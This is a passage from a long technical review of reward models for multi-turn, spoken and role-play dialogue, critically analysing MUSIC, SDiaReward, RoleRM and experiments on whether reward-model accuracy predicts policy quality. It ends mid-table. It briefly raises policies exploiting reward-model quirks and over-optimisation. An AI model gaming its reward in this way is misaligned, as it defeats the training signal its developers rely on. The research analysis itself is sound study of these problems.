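RRD's error on session ratings was 30% lower than that of the constant prediction, yet training on it made the policy much worse. GELI's error, 177, was almost the same as RRD's, but the policy trained on it was far better. A reward model's accuracy in predicting the total is evidently a poor guide to whether it credits the right replies.

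Lee and colleagues trained each reward model and policy only once. They also acknowledge that small changes to the prompt can change the division considerably. The training signal came from ratings of whole conversations, but workers judged single replies to existing histories, so the evaluation did not test whether the policies produced better conversations.

Three papers from 2026 get turn-level credit from other sources. *EIBench* simulates a user whose emotional state changes after every reply and uses that change as the reward for the turn. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* keeps a checked final outcome and adds credit based on the user's next reaction. *MICA* combines immediate rewards with the total reward from later turns.

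Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* that adding plausible but badly designed rewards for individual turns lowered performance on customer-service tasks by up to 14 percentage points. They recommend using recorded conversations to check which turn rewards distinguish successes from failures before training on them.

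## MUSIC, 2025: training pairs that differ at every turn

Comparing whole conversations usually requires a judge, human or machine, to read both and choose one. In December 2025, Li and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind introduced MUSIC (multi-step instruction contrast), a method that avoids this step. A language model writes two versions of a conversation and deliberately makes one worse, so the label is fixed before anyone reads either version. The method was meant to fill a gap they had noticed in public preference data, where the longer pairs typically differ only in the final reply.

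### Making a pair

A turn here means a user's message together with the reply to it. Li and colleagues take a conversation from an existing preference dataset, pick one of its turns at random, and keep everything up to that point. Both versions start from this prefix. For up to five further turns, the procedure then runs as follows:

1. A model playing the user reads each version and writes the next question for it.
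2. In the version that will be labelled "chosen", a model playing the assistant answers the question.
3. In the "rejected" version, the assistant model first writes an altered instruction, closely related to the user's question but different in meaning. It then writes a good answer to the altered instruction that is a bad answer to the real question.
4. The software deletes the altered instruction and adds only the real question and the misdirected answer to the conversation.

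Gemini 1.5 Pro played both parts.

In an invented example, a user has asked how to grow tomatoes on a balcony, and the assistant has recommended a large pot. That exchange is the prefix. In both versions, the simulated user then asks which varieties tolerate shade. The chosen assistant names two that do. The rejected assistant answers a different question, which varieties stay small, and recommends two compact plants that need full sun. The next questions can differ because each simulated user has read a different answer. In the chosen version, the user asks about fertiliser and gets a feeding schedule. In the rejected version, the user asks whether the compact plants will fruit with three hours of sun a day, and the assistant explains how to tell when a tomato is ripe.

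Each rejected reply is fluent and may be accurate, so a reward model has to check it against the question to see what is wrong. If a conversation's score is again the sum of its turns' merits, every simulated turn should favour the chosen version, because the assistant in the rejected version fails to answer the question each time.

Because the two versions differ at every simulated turn, the label is very consistent, but a reward model could label nearly every pair correctly by reading only the last question and answer. MUSIC never mixes good and bad simulated turns in one version, so it can't show how much a single mistake matters. It also teaches only one kind of mistake directly. The paper mentions replies that contradict earlier ones as another way to spoil a conversation, but the prompt asks only for an answer to a neighbouring question.

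The text may contain other clues. The chosen replies come from an ordinary chat prompt, while the rejected ones come from a longer prompt that asks for an altered instruction and an answer. If the second prompt tends to produce shorter or stiffer replies, the reward model can learn to recognise which prompt produced a reply.

Li and colleagues assume the chosen version is better because of how they built the pairs, and they report no check of this by human readers. Such a check can be small. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three licensed practitioners to judge 200 pairs from *PRMB*, their benchmark of counselling dialogues in which the rejected replies contain subtle, deliberate flaws. The majority agreed with the intended label in 96% of the pairs.

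### A gain of 1.5 points on *RewardBench*

Li and colleagues took the original data from the second release of the Skywork preference collection and removed the longest conversations, which left about 73,000 pairs. MUSIC added about 31,000. The researchers trained a baseline reward model on the original pairs alone and another on both sets. Both models started from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, and used the Bradley–Terry loss.

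They tested both on *RewardBench*, using only its four main categories. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the four, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) explains, so 358 chat pairs count as much as 1,431 reasoning pairs:

| Category | Pairs | Original data | With MUSIC | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 91.9% | 91.6% | −0.3 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 83.8% | 85.1% | +1.3 |
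| Safety | 740 | 88.4% | 89.7% | +1.3 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 78.6% | 82.5% | +3.9 |
| Unweighted mean | 2,985 | 85.7% | 87.2% | +1.5 |

The changes in the first three rows correspond to one fewer pair ranked correctly, six more and ten more. Reasoning accounts for nearly two-thirds of the overall improvement.

The paper doesn't give the counts needed for a paired significance test, but we can estimate some limits. If the two models made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, and the gap between them would have a standard error of about 1.0 point and a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 3.5. But both models started from the same network and saw the same 73,000 pairs, so they probably share many mistakes. The gap is significant by the usual standard if they disagree on fewer than about one pair in six, which seems likely. The gap is therefore probably larger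 than sampling error, though not by much.

The rise in reasoning looks safer, at about 2.4 standard errors even if the mistakes were unrelated, but it may be less certain than that figure suggests. Most of the reasoning pairs are code, which Lambert and colleagues took from the same 164 programming problems in each of six languages. If a model tended to get all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong, the standard error of the difference could rise from 1.6 points to as much as 2.6. None of these figures includes variation between training runs, and Li and colleagues report one run of each model.

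Even if the gap is real, the multi-turn contrast may not be the cause. Both models trained for 2,500 steps with 64 pairs per step, or 160,000 pairs. The baseline went through its data about 2.2 times, while the other model went through its larger set 1.5 times. Li and colleagues themselves suggest fewer than two passes to limit overfitting, so the baseline may have been at a disadvantage. Adding ordinary pairs can also help, as it did when *RewardBench 2* added the Tulu data to the Skywork data.

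The pattern of the gains is also puzzling, because the Chat Hard category improved by only six pairs while the largest gain came in mathematics and code. About half of the Chat Hard pairs have a rejected reply written for a similar but different prompt, which is almost exactly the mistake MUSIC trains a model to recognise. Li and colleagues suggest that coherent, well-ordered conversations may help a model judge chains of reasoning, but they did not test this. Fewer repetitions of the old data would be a simpler explanation.

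By the worked calculation, an accuracy of 85.7% implies a correlation with true quality of 0.90, and 87.2% implies 0.92. If this gain carried over fully to the policy's own replies, the benefit of best-of-N would increase by about 2%, and three-turn conversations steered by the better model would win only about 52% of the time. Any clear advantage in conversation would therefore have to come from a skill that *RewardBench* doesn't measure.

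### Steering conversations of three turns

Li and colleagues tested for that skill by letting each reward model steer a chatbot. They drew 1,000 opening prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was the policy. At each of three turns, the policy wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the conversation continued from the one the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared a conversation steered by the MUSIC model with one steered by the baseline and chose the better one. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, because LLM judges often favour a particular position.

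On both sets of prompts, Gemini chose conversations steered by the MUSIC model more often than those steered by the other reward model, and this lead generally grew with the number of candidates. Conversations steered by either reward model clearly beat those in which the policy wrote its most probable reply at each step. The growing lead is encouraging because the normal model also predicts that a better reward model gains more from extra candidates. In a single comparison over 1,000 conversations, though, a win rate must exceed about 53% before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

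At every step, the reward models chose between replies to the same history, which is the skill that last-turn comparisons train. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the MUSIC model chooses better next replies. It did not include ranking two complete conversations, which MUSIC's training pairs required, so the model's accuracy at that task is unknown.

Li and colleagues adapted the judge's instructions from a prompt for single replies. The instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, but not consistency from one turn to the next, which the paper gives as a reason why conversations are harder to evaluate.

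Li and colleagues kept the conversations to three turns because the reward models and the policy could take in only 2,048 tokens. A chatbot has little chance to forget an early request in so short a conversation. The simulated user was prompted only to ask the next question, while real users complain and repeat themselves. The earlier trials by Suh and colleagues showed that training against a prompted simulator can bring no benefit with real people.

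Best-of-8 is also mild optimisation, with a divergence of about 1.2 per turn. Nobody has reported training a policy against the MUSIC reward model by reinforcement learning, where errors would matter more. A policy that continues its own conversations can fill the history with its own repeated patterns. Baldo and colleagues noticed that their counselling policy often began its replies with "Okay", so the reward model was soon scoring new replies to conversations full of earlier ones that began the same way.

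### Can a language model stand in for human judges?

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training conversations, played the user in the test and judged the results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce biases. *Preference Leakage*, a 2025 paper by a different group (Li, Sun and colleagues), measured a bias of this kind. The group had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two small language models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against each other.

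The researchers scored how much each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers. The score would be 25% if a judge gave its own copy 62.5% of the wins and the rival judge gave that copy only 37.5%. Across two benchmarks, the scores for the Gemini and GPT-4o pair averaged 24% with one small model and 28% with the other. The averages for Gemini and Llama were 16% and 22%, and those for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero.

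The bias in MUSIC's test is probably smaller. The same Gemma policy wrote the replies on both sides, and Gemini wrote both the chosen and the rejected training conversations, so a general preference for Gemini's style would not distinguish chosen from rejected. The reward model could still have learned Gemini's standard for what counts as answering a question, which the judge also applies but users might not share.

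Whether this matters depends on how well language models agree with people about entire conversations, and the evidence is mixed. The most discouraging results come from *InterMT*, a collection of text-and-image conversations with 32,459 sets of human preferences. Its annotators rated each turn on four qualities, such as fit with the context, and each whole conversation on five, such as completeness.

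When language models from early 2025 scored the same material, they agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Their correlations with human scores averaged 0.18 to 0.24 for turns and 0.09 to 0.19 for conversations. When they compared two items directly, they did little better than guessing, averaging 50% to 55% for both turns and conversations. *InterMT* concludes that models judge single turns more accurately, but in the direct comparisons half of the ten model and prompt combinations did better on whole conversations. The paper advises against replacing human annotators for now.

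Text alone seems to be much easier to judge. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used 600 everyday conversations between students and chatbots, each two to ten turns long and annotated by five researchers. Four large language models agreed with the majority of the researchers on 78% to 81% of the pairs when ties were left out, and on 65% to 68% when they were included. Gemini 1.5 Pro wasn't one of the four. If it agrees with people about as often on the conversations in the MUSIC experiment, its judgments are noisy but useful, and the MUSIC model's true advantage may be larger than the win rates show.

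Tang and colleagues also trained their own reward model. To depend less on any one judge, they used labels from five language models on about 11,000 pairs of conversations. During training, the method estimated each judge's accuracy separately for pairs where the first conversation was better and pairs where the second was, and gave less weight to unreliable judges. They added scoring layers to an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model, which they left unchanged. The result agreed with the human majority on 81.9% of pairs without ties, slightly more than any of the large judges. The test had only 600 conversations, probably 300 pairs, so a lead of one point could easily be chance. But the small model at least matched judges that cost far more to run, on a test labelled by people.

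### Labels for turns or for conversations?

The same people judged both single turns and whole conversations for *InterMT*, so the two kinds of label can also be compared directly. Reward models trained on judgements of single turns captured human preferences better than those trained on judgements of whole conversations. This appears to conflict with the Education Dialogue experiments, where whole-conversation labels produced the better policies. The difference may be because *InterMT* tested how well reward models predict preferences, while the Education Dialogue experiments tested the resulting policies.

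Each pair in MUSIC has one label for the whole conversation, but that label applies to every simulated turn, so the reward model doesn't have to work out which turn decided the outcome. This should make the pairs easy to learn from. For the same reason, success on them is weak evidence that a model could learn from real users' preferences, where a good conversation often includes a few poor replies.

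*InterMT* reports that models trained on the first few turns of conversations also predicted preferences about later turns, and did so better when they had seen more turns. The benefit shrank as the later turns got further from those used in training. Training on five simulated turns may therefore help with a somewhat longer conversation, but it is weak preparation for one of 30 turns.

### Does multi-turn data help because of the extra turns?

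*TurnWise* includes the control that the MUSIC experiments lack. One of its tests compares a chatbot's reply at the end of a conversation with the same chatbot's reply to the same question asked alone. Each question makes sense without the earlier turns, which can only help or distract. A win rate below 50% means the chatbot answers worse in conversation. Nine of the ten chatbots tested scored below 50%, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat at 40.2% and GPT-5.2 at 47.6%. The gap had little to do with general ability, since the only model above 50% was Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest.

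Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to the training data of a seven-billion-parameter chatbot narrowed the gap. To find out whether the extra turns were responsible, the *TurnWise* team cut the added conversations short and trained again. The table gives the win rates against the chatbot's own single-turn replies, first for fine-tuning on good replies and then for direct preference optimisation:

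| Added conversations | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| Cut to one user message | 40.2% | 38.9% |
| Up to two | 43.5% | 41.6% |
| Up to four | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| Up to eight | 41.9% | 40.9% |

Fine-tuning on the full conversations gained 11.8 points, and fine-tuning on single-turn versions of the new data gained 10.1. With preference optimisation, the gains were 5.9 and 3.9 points. The team reasonably concludes that extra chat data can't explain the whole improvement. It does explain most of it on this measure, and the remaining differences are small given that each result comes from a single training run. These results are for chatbots, so the proportions may not carry over to reward models. The obvious next experiment for MUSIC would be to cut its 31,000 pairs to one simulated turn and train a third reward model on them.

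The technical report *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026), from a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a different use of conversation history. After fine-tuning, the team trained its three-billion-parameter chatbot against a scalar reward model and then against a pairwise one. The pairwise model compares the chatbot's new reply with a reference answer, and the chatbot receives a reward if its reply wins. In conversations, the pairwise model also takes the full history as input.

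Its training pairs consist of responses from a strong model and a weak one, with a checklist to filter out doubtful labels. Because a pairwise model can favour whichever reply comes first, the loss includes a penalty for inconsistency. If $d(a,b)$ is the predicted advantage of reply $a$ over reply $b$ when $a$ comes first, the penalty is the average of

$$\big(d(a,b) + d(b,a)\big)^2,$$

which is zero when swapping the replies merely reverses the sign.

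| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After the scalar reward model | After the pairwise reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Challenge (conversations) | 44.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 |
| Arena-Hard V2 (difficult requests) | 60.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
| LiveCodeBench V6 (programming) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

The Nanbeige team credits the gain on Multi-Challenge to using context. The figures fit that explanation, because the second stage raised the Multi-Challenge score by more than twice as much as the first, while the Arena-Hard score rose by about the same amount in both. But the second stage also brought new training pairs, a different form of reward and more training, any of which could have contributed. The pairwise model's labels still concern the final reply, so they have the usual limits of last-turn comparisons.

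## SDiaReward and RoleRM, 2025 and 2026: spoken conversation and role play

Most accuracy gains described so far were a few points, measured on written conversations with a general assistant. In speech and role play, specialised reward models have beaten general-purpose judges by about 20 points. Sampling error can't explain leads that large, but their value still depends on how the researchers made the test pairs.

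### Scoring a conversation from its sound

The words "I'm fine" can sound cheerful or resentful, and a transcript doesn't show which. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on the audio itself. They started from the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts text and sound. The reward model's input is a conversation of several turns, each with its recording and transcript, plus an instruction to judge either natural delivery or colloquial style.

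Instead of using only the last token's hidden state, SDiaReward averages the states of all $L$ tokens:

$$r = \mathbf{W} \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{h}_i$$

Training then uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with a small penalty that keeps the scores centred near zero. With averaging, the larger model was right on 96.7% of all test pairs, compared with 50.1% when the score came from the last state alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because the relevant information is spread over the conversation. But the last state can draw on everything before it, and the smaller model was right more often than the larger one when using only that state (61.6%), so the cause may be a training problem. Averaging also suits any cue that runs through a whole recording, such as its sound quality.

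The model doesn't always receive the whole conversation, because Lu and colleagues cut or pad each one to 30 seconds of audio, and the conversations in their dataset average 40 seconds.

### Real recordings against cloned voices

For the delivery pairs, the team collected human conversations from three sources: YouTube podcasts and interviews ("wild"), the MELD collection of television dialogue ("semi-wild"), and DailyTalk, a set of scripted recordings. They then used the speech generator SoulX-Podcast to clone the speakers' voices and generate speech with the same words. The human recording is always labeled as preferred over the synthetic one. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the results, and the team dropped pairs with poor content or coherence, which left 96 hours of human speech and 110 hours of synthetic speech.

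For the colloquial pairs, five language models wrote 2,500 dialogues on 250 topics in a written style. The models then rewrote every turn as casual speech, with shorter sentences and fillers such as "um" and "you know". The casual version is labeled as the better one. As in MUSIC, the label is fixed before anyone compares the two versions, and the versions differ throughout the conversation.

Lu and colleagues stratified the benchmark, ESDR-Bench, so that common kinds of conversation don't dominate it. They sorted the delivery pairs by features such as laughter, sighs and emotion, and took at most 50 conversations from each category. If a category had fewer than 50, they took them all, so the rarest categories have no training examples. The colloquial test is easier in this respect because it uses one dialogue from each topic, and the other nine are in the training data.

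The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. The two averages for delivery weight every pair equally and every subset equally:

| Model | Wild | Semi-wild | Scripted | Delivery, over pairs | Delivery, over subsets | Colloquial style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward, 7 billion parameters | 100.0 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| SDiaReward, 3 billion | 99.4 | 55.4 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
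| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 70.5 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 52.6 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 98.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 71.3 | 62.8 | 56.0 | 65.3 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 3 Omni, 30 billion | 64.5 | 54.6 | 48.8 | 58.2 | 56.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni, 7 billion | 51.6 | 51.4 | 52.4 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 49.2 |

SDiaReward beats the best judges only on delivery. On colloquial style, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on four more of the 250 pairs than the larger SDiaReward model. The network that model was trained from, shown in the last row, scored at about chance on both tests, so the training accounts for the entire gain.

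A pipeline that transcribes the audio and asks a text model to judge the transcripts would fail at judging delivery. Both versions contain the same words, so their transcripts should be identical and the expected accuracy is 50%, unless transcription errors reveal which is which. The same pipeline could do well on colloquial style, where the words differ.

The published percentages are consistent with SDiaReward being scored on 1,476 delivery pairs and the other models on 1,516. Most of the 40 missing pairs are semi-wild. Their absence hardly affects the comparison, because the larger SDiaReward model would still have scored 94% if it had been wrong on all of them.

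The smaller model's average falls by nine points when each subset counts equally, because its accuracy on the semi-wild pairs was close to chance. Lu and colleagues suggest that these pairs need a larger model, but the same small model scored 78.5% on them when trained without the centring penalty, so size can't be the only explanation.

### Preference or origin?

In the delivery data, every preferred version is human speech and every rejected version comes from one speech generator. A model can therefore get every label right by learning to recognise that generator. It could also use traces of the original recordings, such as room noise or the effects of the software the team used to clean them up.

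A detector of synthetic speech is a useful baseline for this reason, and Lu and colleagues cite a publicly available one. It has learned to tell fake audio from real audio, with no training on what makes a conversation pleasant. If it scored nearly as high as SDiaReward, that would show that a model can pass the delivery test without judging the conversation. A low score would be less informative, because a detector can miss fakes from an unfamiliar generator, whereas SDiaReward trained on many hours of speech from the generator used in the test. A detector trained on those same recordings would have the same labels as SDiaReward.

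Lu and colleagues conclude that their model measures how expressive a conversation is, not just superficial signs of synthesis. Their main evidence is that human recordings of scripted dialogue scored lower than those from podcasts, even when the model ranked both correctly. Podcasts may well be more expressive, but their recording conditions also differ. Comparisons within one conversation also don't put scores from different sources on a common scale.

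A small listening study gives a better idea of how reliable the labels are. Three people judged each of 75 pairs, and on the 20 pairs drawn at random they agreed with the labels 76.7% of the time. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 58% to 95%, but the larger model's accuracy is above even its upper end. The model therefore matches the labels more closely than people do, as one would expect if it partly recognises how the audio was made.

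The study also allows a rough estimate of how well each model predicts listeners' preferences. If people choose the human recording 77% of the time and their choices are unrelated to the models' mistakes, SDiaReward would agree with an individual listener about 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 62%. SDiaReward's 24-point lead in identifying human recordings would shrink to about 13 points in predicting what a listener prefers.

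That would still be a large advantage, but it might not carry over to a chatbot. All of a spoken chatbot's candidate replies are synthetic, so recognising a human voice doesn't help choose among them. The skill that best-of-N needs could be tested with pairs where both versions are synthetic and listeners prefer one.

### RoleRM and its seven tasks

In role play, a reply can be fluent and helpful but wrong for the character. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, built a benchmark of seven role-play skills and an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Each test item gives a character profile and a conversation with two possible final replies, so the benchmark compares only last turns, even in its task on coherence over several turns.

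The table compares RoleRM with the best open reward model, InternLM2-20B, and the best LLM judge, GPT-5 mini. The judge's average comes from the *RoleRMBench Leaderboard*.

| Task | What a good reply does | RoleRM | InternLM2-20B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Opens the story, advances it or works in the user's ideas | 90.7% | 70.4% | 68.5% |
| Scene transition | Moves smoothly to another time or place | 90.9% | 72.7% | 68.9% |
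| Role consistency | Keeps the character's identity, tone and outlook | 80.3% | 67.6% | 59.9% |
| Instruction following | Carries out or refuses a request in character | 94.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| Safety | Avoids unsafe content without breaking the role | 91.5% | 66.1% | 70.3% |
| Multi-turn coherence | Remembers and fits earlier events | 82.5% | 68.3% | 73.0% |
| Attractiveness | Holds the user's interest | 88.2% | 75.0% | 65.4% |
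| Average | | 88.3% | 70.6% | 69.3% |

The improvement of over 24% given in the paper's summary is relative; the lead over InternLM2-20B is 17.7 percentage points. Judging by the published percentages, there are only about 430 test pairs, or 50 to 71 per task, so differences between single tasks are uncertain, but the overall lead is more than six standard errors. RoleRM scores lowest on role consistency and multi-turn coherence, the two tasks that seem to depend most on remembering the profile and the earlier conversation.

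Other LLM judges did no better than GPT-5 mini. GPT-4o scored 69.1%, GPT-5 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.2%, though all of these are old models by now. CharacterRM, an earlier reward model trained for role play, scored 61.1%, so special training for role play isn't enough by itself.

### Turning rankings into pairs

Ding and colleagues call their labels "continuous implicit preferences". Annotators ranked five replies to the same message from best to worst, without scoring them, and the team turned each ranking into pairs with one winner and one loser. The loss is the standard Bradley–Terry loss. The labels are continuous only in the sense that a ranking shows degrees of quality, because the best reply wins all its pairs and a middling one wins some.

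The team tried three ways of forming the pairs. If the order is A, B, C, D, E, pairing only neighbours (A with B, B with C and so on) gives four pairs, pairing the best and the worst with all the others gives seven, and using every combination gives ten. Training on neighbours alone didn't converge reliably, probably because the differences between them were small and the labels noisy. The other two methods worked better, and both became more stable once several annotators had checked the uncertain cases.

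The final model was also trained on other role-play dialogues and general preference data, so its score can't be credited to the rankings alone. The fairest comparison is with a reward model that started from the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model but was trained on general preferences. It scored 65.1%, so RoleRM's data and training settings account for a gain of about 23 points. Part of that gain may come from the similarity between RoleRM's training data and the benchmark. The training data include different examples from the same four dialogue collections, and the annotators followed the same seven criteria.

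The replies in these test pairs could also contain clues to who wrote them. The preferred replies come from human-written novels, films and television scripts. Where a collection had no rejected replies, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote them. To reduce this risk, Ding and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 rephrase the human lines so that both replies had a similar style. The annotators' disagreement rate fell from 14.2% to 2.8%. The paper describes these disagreements as misjudgements of which reply was the good one, so the rate seems to measure how often annotators missed the intended label more than how often they disagreed with each other.

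Rephrasing makes a stylistic shortcut harder to use, but it may leave its own traces. Unlike the general models, RoleRM trained on pairs made from existing dialogues by a similar procedure, so it could have learned those traces. Testing RoleRM on the two final replies alone, without the profile or the conversation, would show how much of its accuracy depends on the role.

The benchmark is also limited to clear cases. Of 1,000 initial pairs, 713 passed an automatic filter, and human annotators kept 172. They kept a pair only if one reply was better in some respect and no worse in any other. A chatbot's candidate replies will often involve the trade-offs that this rule removes. Accuracy on held-out rankings of five generated replies would better indicate how well RoleRM could choose among them.

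### A reward model for turn-taking

Neither SDiaReward nor RoleRM specifically scores timing, which also matters in speech. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for chatbots that can listen and speak at the same time. Such a chatbot may interrupt when the user only pauses to think, or stop talking when the user says "uh-huh". The reward model writes separate analyses of the content and the timing, then gives a single score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

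Most of the training data were synthetic dialogues with deliberate errors, which made the labels easy to produce. The team added 389 real dialogues, 289 of them between people and machines. On new synthetic dialogues from the same source, the model was right 98.5% of the time. On 44 real conversations with machines, it was right 77.3% of the time and GPT-4o 68.2%, a difference of only four conversations.

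When Chen and colleagues left out the real training data, accuracy barely changed on synthetic dialogues, at 97.5%, but fell to 56.8% on real conversations with machines. This is direct evidence that a model can be nearly perfect on synthetic errors and little better than guessing on real ones. The real test has only 44 conversations, but the 20-point fall still amounts to nine of them. The few hundred real training examples evidently helped the intended use more than the near-perfect synthetic accuracy suggested.

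The test on conversations between people shows why a constant baseline is also needed. The model scored 86.8% and GPT-4o 92.5%. The published accuracies and F1 scores for these two models imply that only three to five of the 53 conversations were labelled as flawed, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would have scored between 91% and 94%.

### From scores to chatbots

None of these three teams used its reward model to train a chatbot or select its replies, so we don't yet know how much these large leads would improve the replies users receive. Ding and colleagues present RoleRM as a basis for later training. Lu and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit SDiaReward's sensitivity to recording conditions, and advise caution in using it for optimisation. Chen and colleagues say they lacked the resources to try reinforcement learning.

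Other work from 2026 did train spoken chatbots, with different rewards. *WavAlign* (2026) argues that one preference score gives too little guidance for the many sounds in a spoken reply. Its method uses preferences to improve only the meaning of a reply and trains the sound to stay close to explicit examples. The method improved content and expressiveness on several benchmarks, which suggests that developers may not want to apply a delivery reward directly to the sound.

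*EchoChat* (2026) rewards how a chatbot meant to show empathy sounds, as well as what it says. Its reward model scores the content of each reply from 0 to 5 and separately gives a 0 or 1 for whether the voice suits the user's emotional state. The team made some of the bad examples by generating speech in the wrong emotional style. Judging whether a voice fits the situation is closer to a spoken chatbot's task than telling a human voice from a synthetic one.

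*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a chatbot's timing with separate rewards for behaviours such as stopping when the user interrupts. The total reward rose and then levelled off, which the paper presents as evidence that training was robust and carried over to other dialogues. This is weak evidence, because over-optimisation produces the same curve. The paper's instructions for an LLM judge are a more useful check, since the judge must compare two turns on timing alone and ignore the quality of the answer.

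## Do more accurate reward models produce better policies? Experiments from 2024 to 2026

Testing whether a more accurate reward model makes a better chatbot requires training or steering policies with several reward models and comparing the results. Researchers have done this repeatedly since 2024, nearly always with single replies to single prompts. Only one experiment below, from 2026, included a test on multi-turn conversations.

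### Three answers from 2024

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies in all three tasks they tested. The policies were three small T5 models that wrote long answers to factual questions, and separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Saving each reward model at different points in its training gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The team trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and judged the answers with three further reward models. They suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

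Wen and colleagues found a positive link in their experiment with flipped labels. For each of the 90 pairs of gold model and proxy, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. If optimising against the gold model raises the gold score from 1 to 3, and optimising against the proxy raises it to 2.2, the share is 60%. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, because proxies of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

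Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had users judge policies trained with different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine public reward models scored them. For each reward model, the team took the highest-scoring reply to each prompt as the preferred one and a reply of random rank as the rejected one. They then trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation and put all nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes in six days.

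The trained policies had Arena scores between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter reward model. The best policy would beat the original about 55% of the time. Of the measures Frick and colleagues tried, accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes best predicted the policies' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with them.

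### Why the 2024 results differ

Wen's and Frick's results are more similar than their descriptions suggest. Frick's correlation is 0.77, and Wen's, measured the same way, are 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. The accuracy paradox is the real exception, and the design of that experiment could explain it in several ways.

The reward models that judged the final answers were right only 70% to 78% of the time, about as often as the best of the reward models under test, and judges this weak can easily misrank two similar policies. The team also compared many reward models of intermediate accuracy with the single most accurate one. If the results were mostly noise, the best result would usually come from an intermediate model, because there were more of them. Finally, accuracy rose with the length of training, which also changes how much a reward model's scores vary. For relevance and completeness,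 the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one.

Wen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the reward models' training data. A model trained on more flipped labels is likely to be worse on every kind of reply, so its accuracy will fall on almost any test. Public reward models, however, differ in their data, size and biases, and two of them can have the same accuracy but make very different mistakes.

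Frick and colleagues' correlation rests on nine reward models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team picked the best predictor after comparing many. The accuracy test and the final votes came from the same website, so a reward model that had learned the tastes of Arena users would do well on both. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlation fell slightly. The team had also chosen reward models that scored highly on *RewardBench*, so their scores there differed little, which makes the negative correlation with that benchmark less surprising.

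Comparing two of the nine reward models gives a direct test of a small gain in accuracy. Athene-RM-70B was right on 66.6% of the Arena votes and Athene-RM-8B on 64.6%. The policies trained with them scored 1216 and 1209, which means that users would prefer the first about 51% of the time. The first policy scored 38 points above the original model and the second 31, so the more accurate reward model gave about a fifth more improvement. The normal-distribution model used for best-of-16 would predict about a tenth more. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the result is compatible with either figure, and with no benefit from the more accurate reward model.

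### *RewardBench 2*: a plateau in reinforcement learning

The team behind *RewardBench 2* ran a larger comparison in 2025. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chatbot derived from Llama 3.1, with 17 different reward models and averaged its results on nine tests of skills such as mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. Before this training, its average was 54.1. They also used the reward models for best-of-16 selection on a partly different set of tests, so the last two columns of the table are not comparable with each other:

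| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
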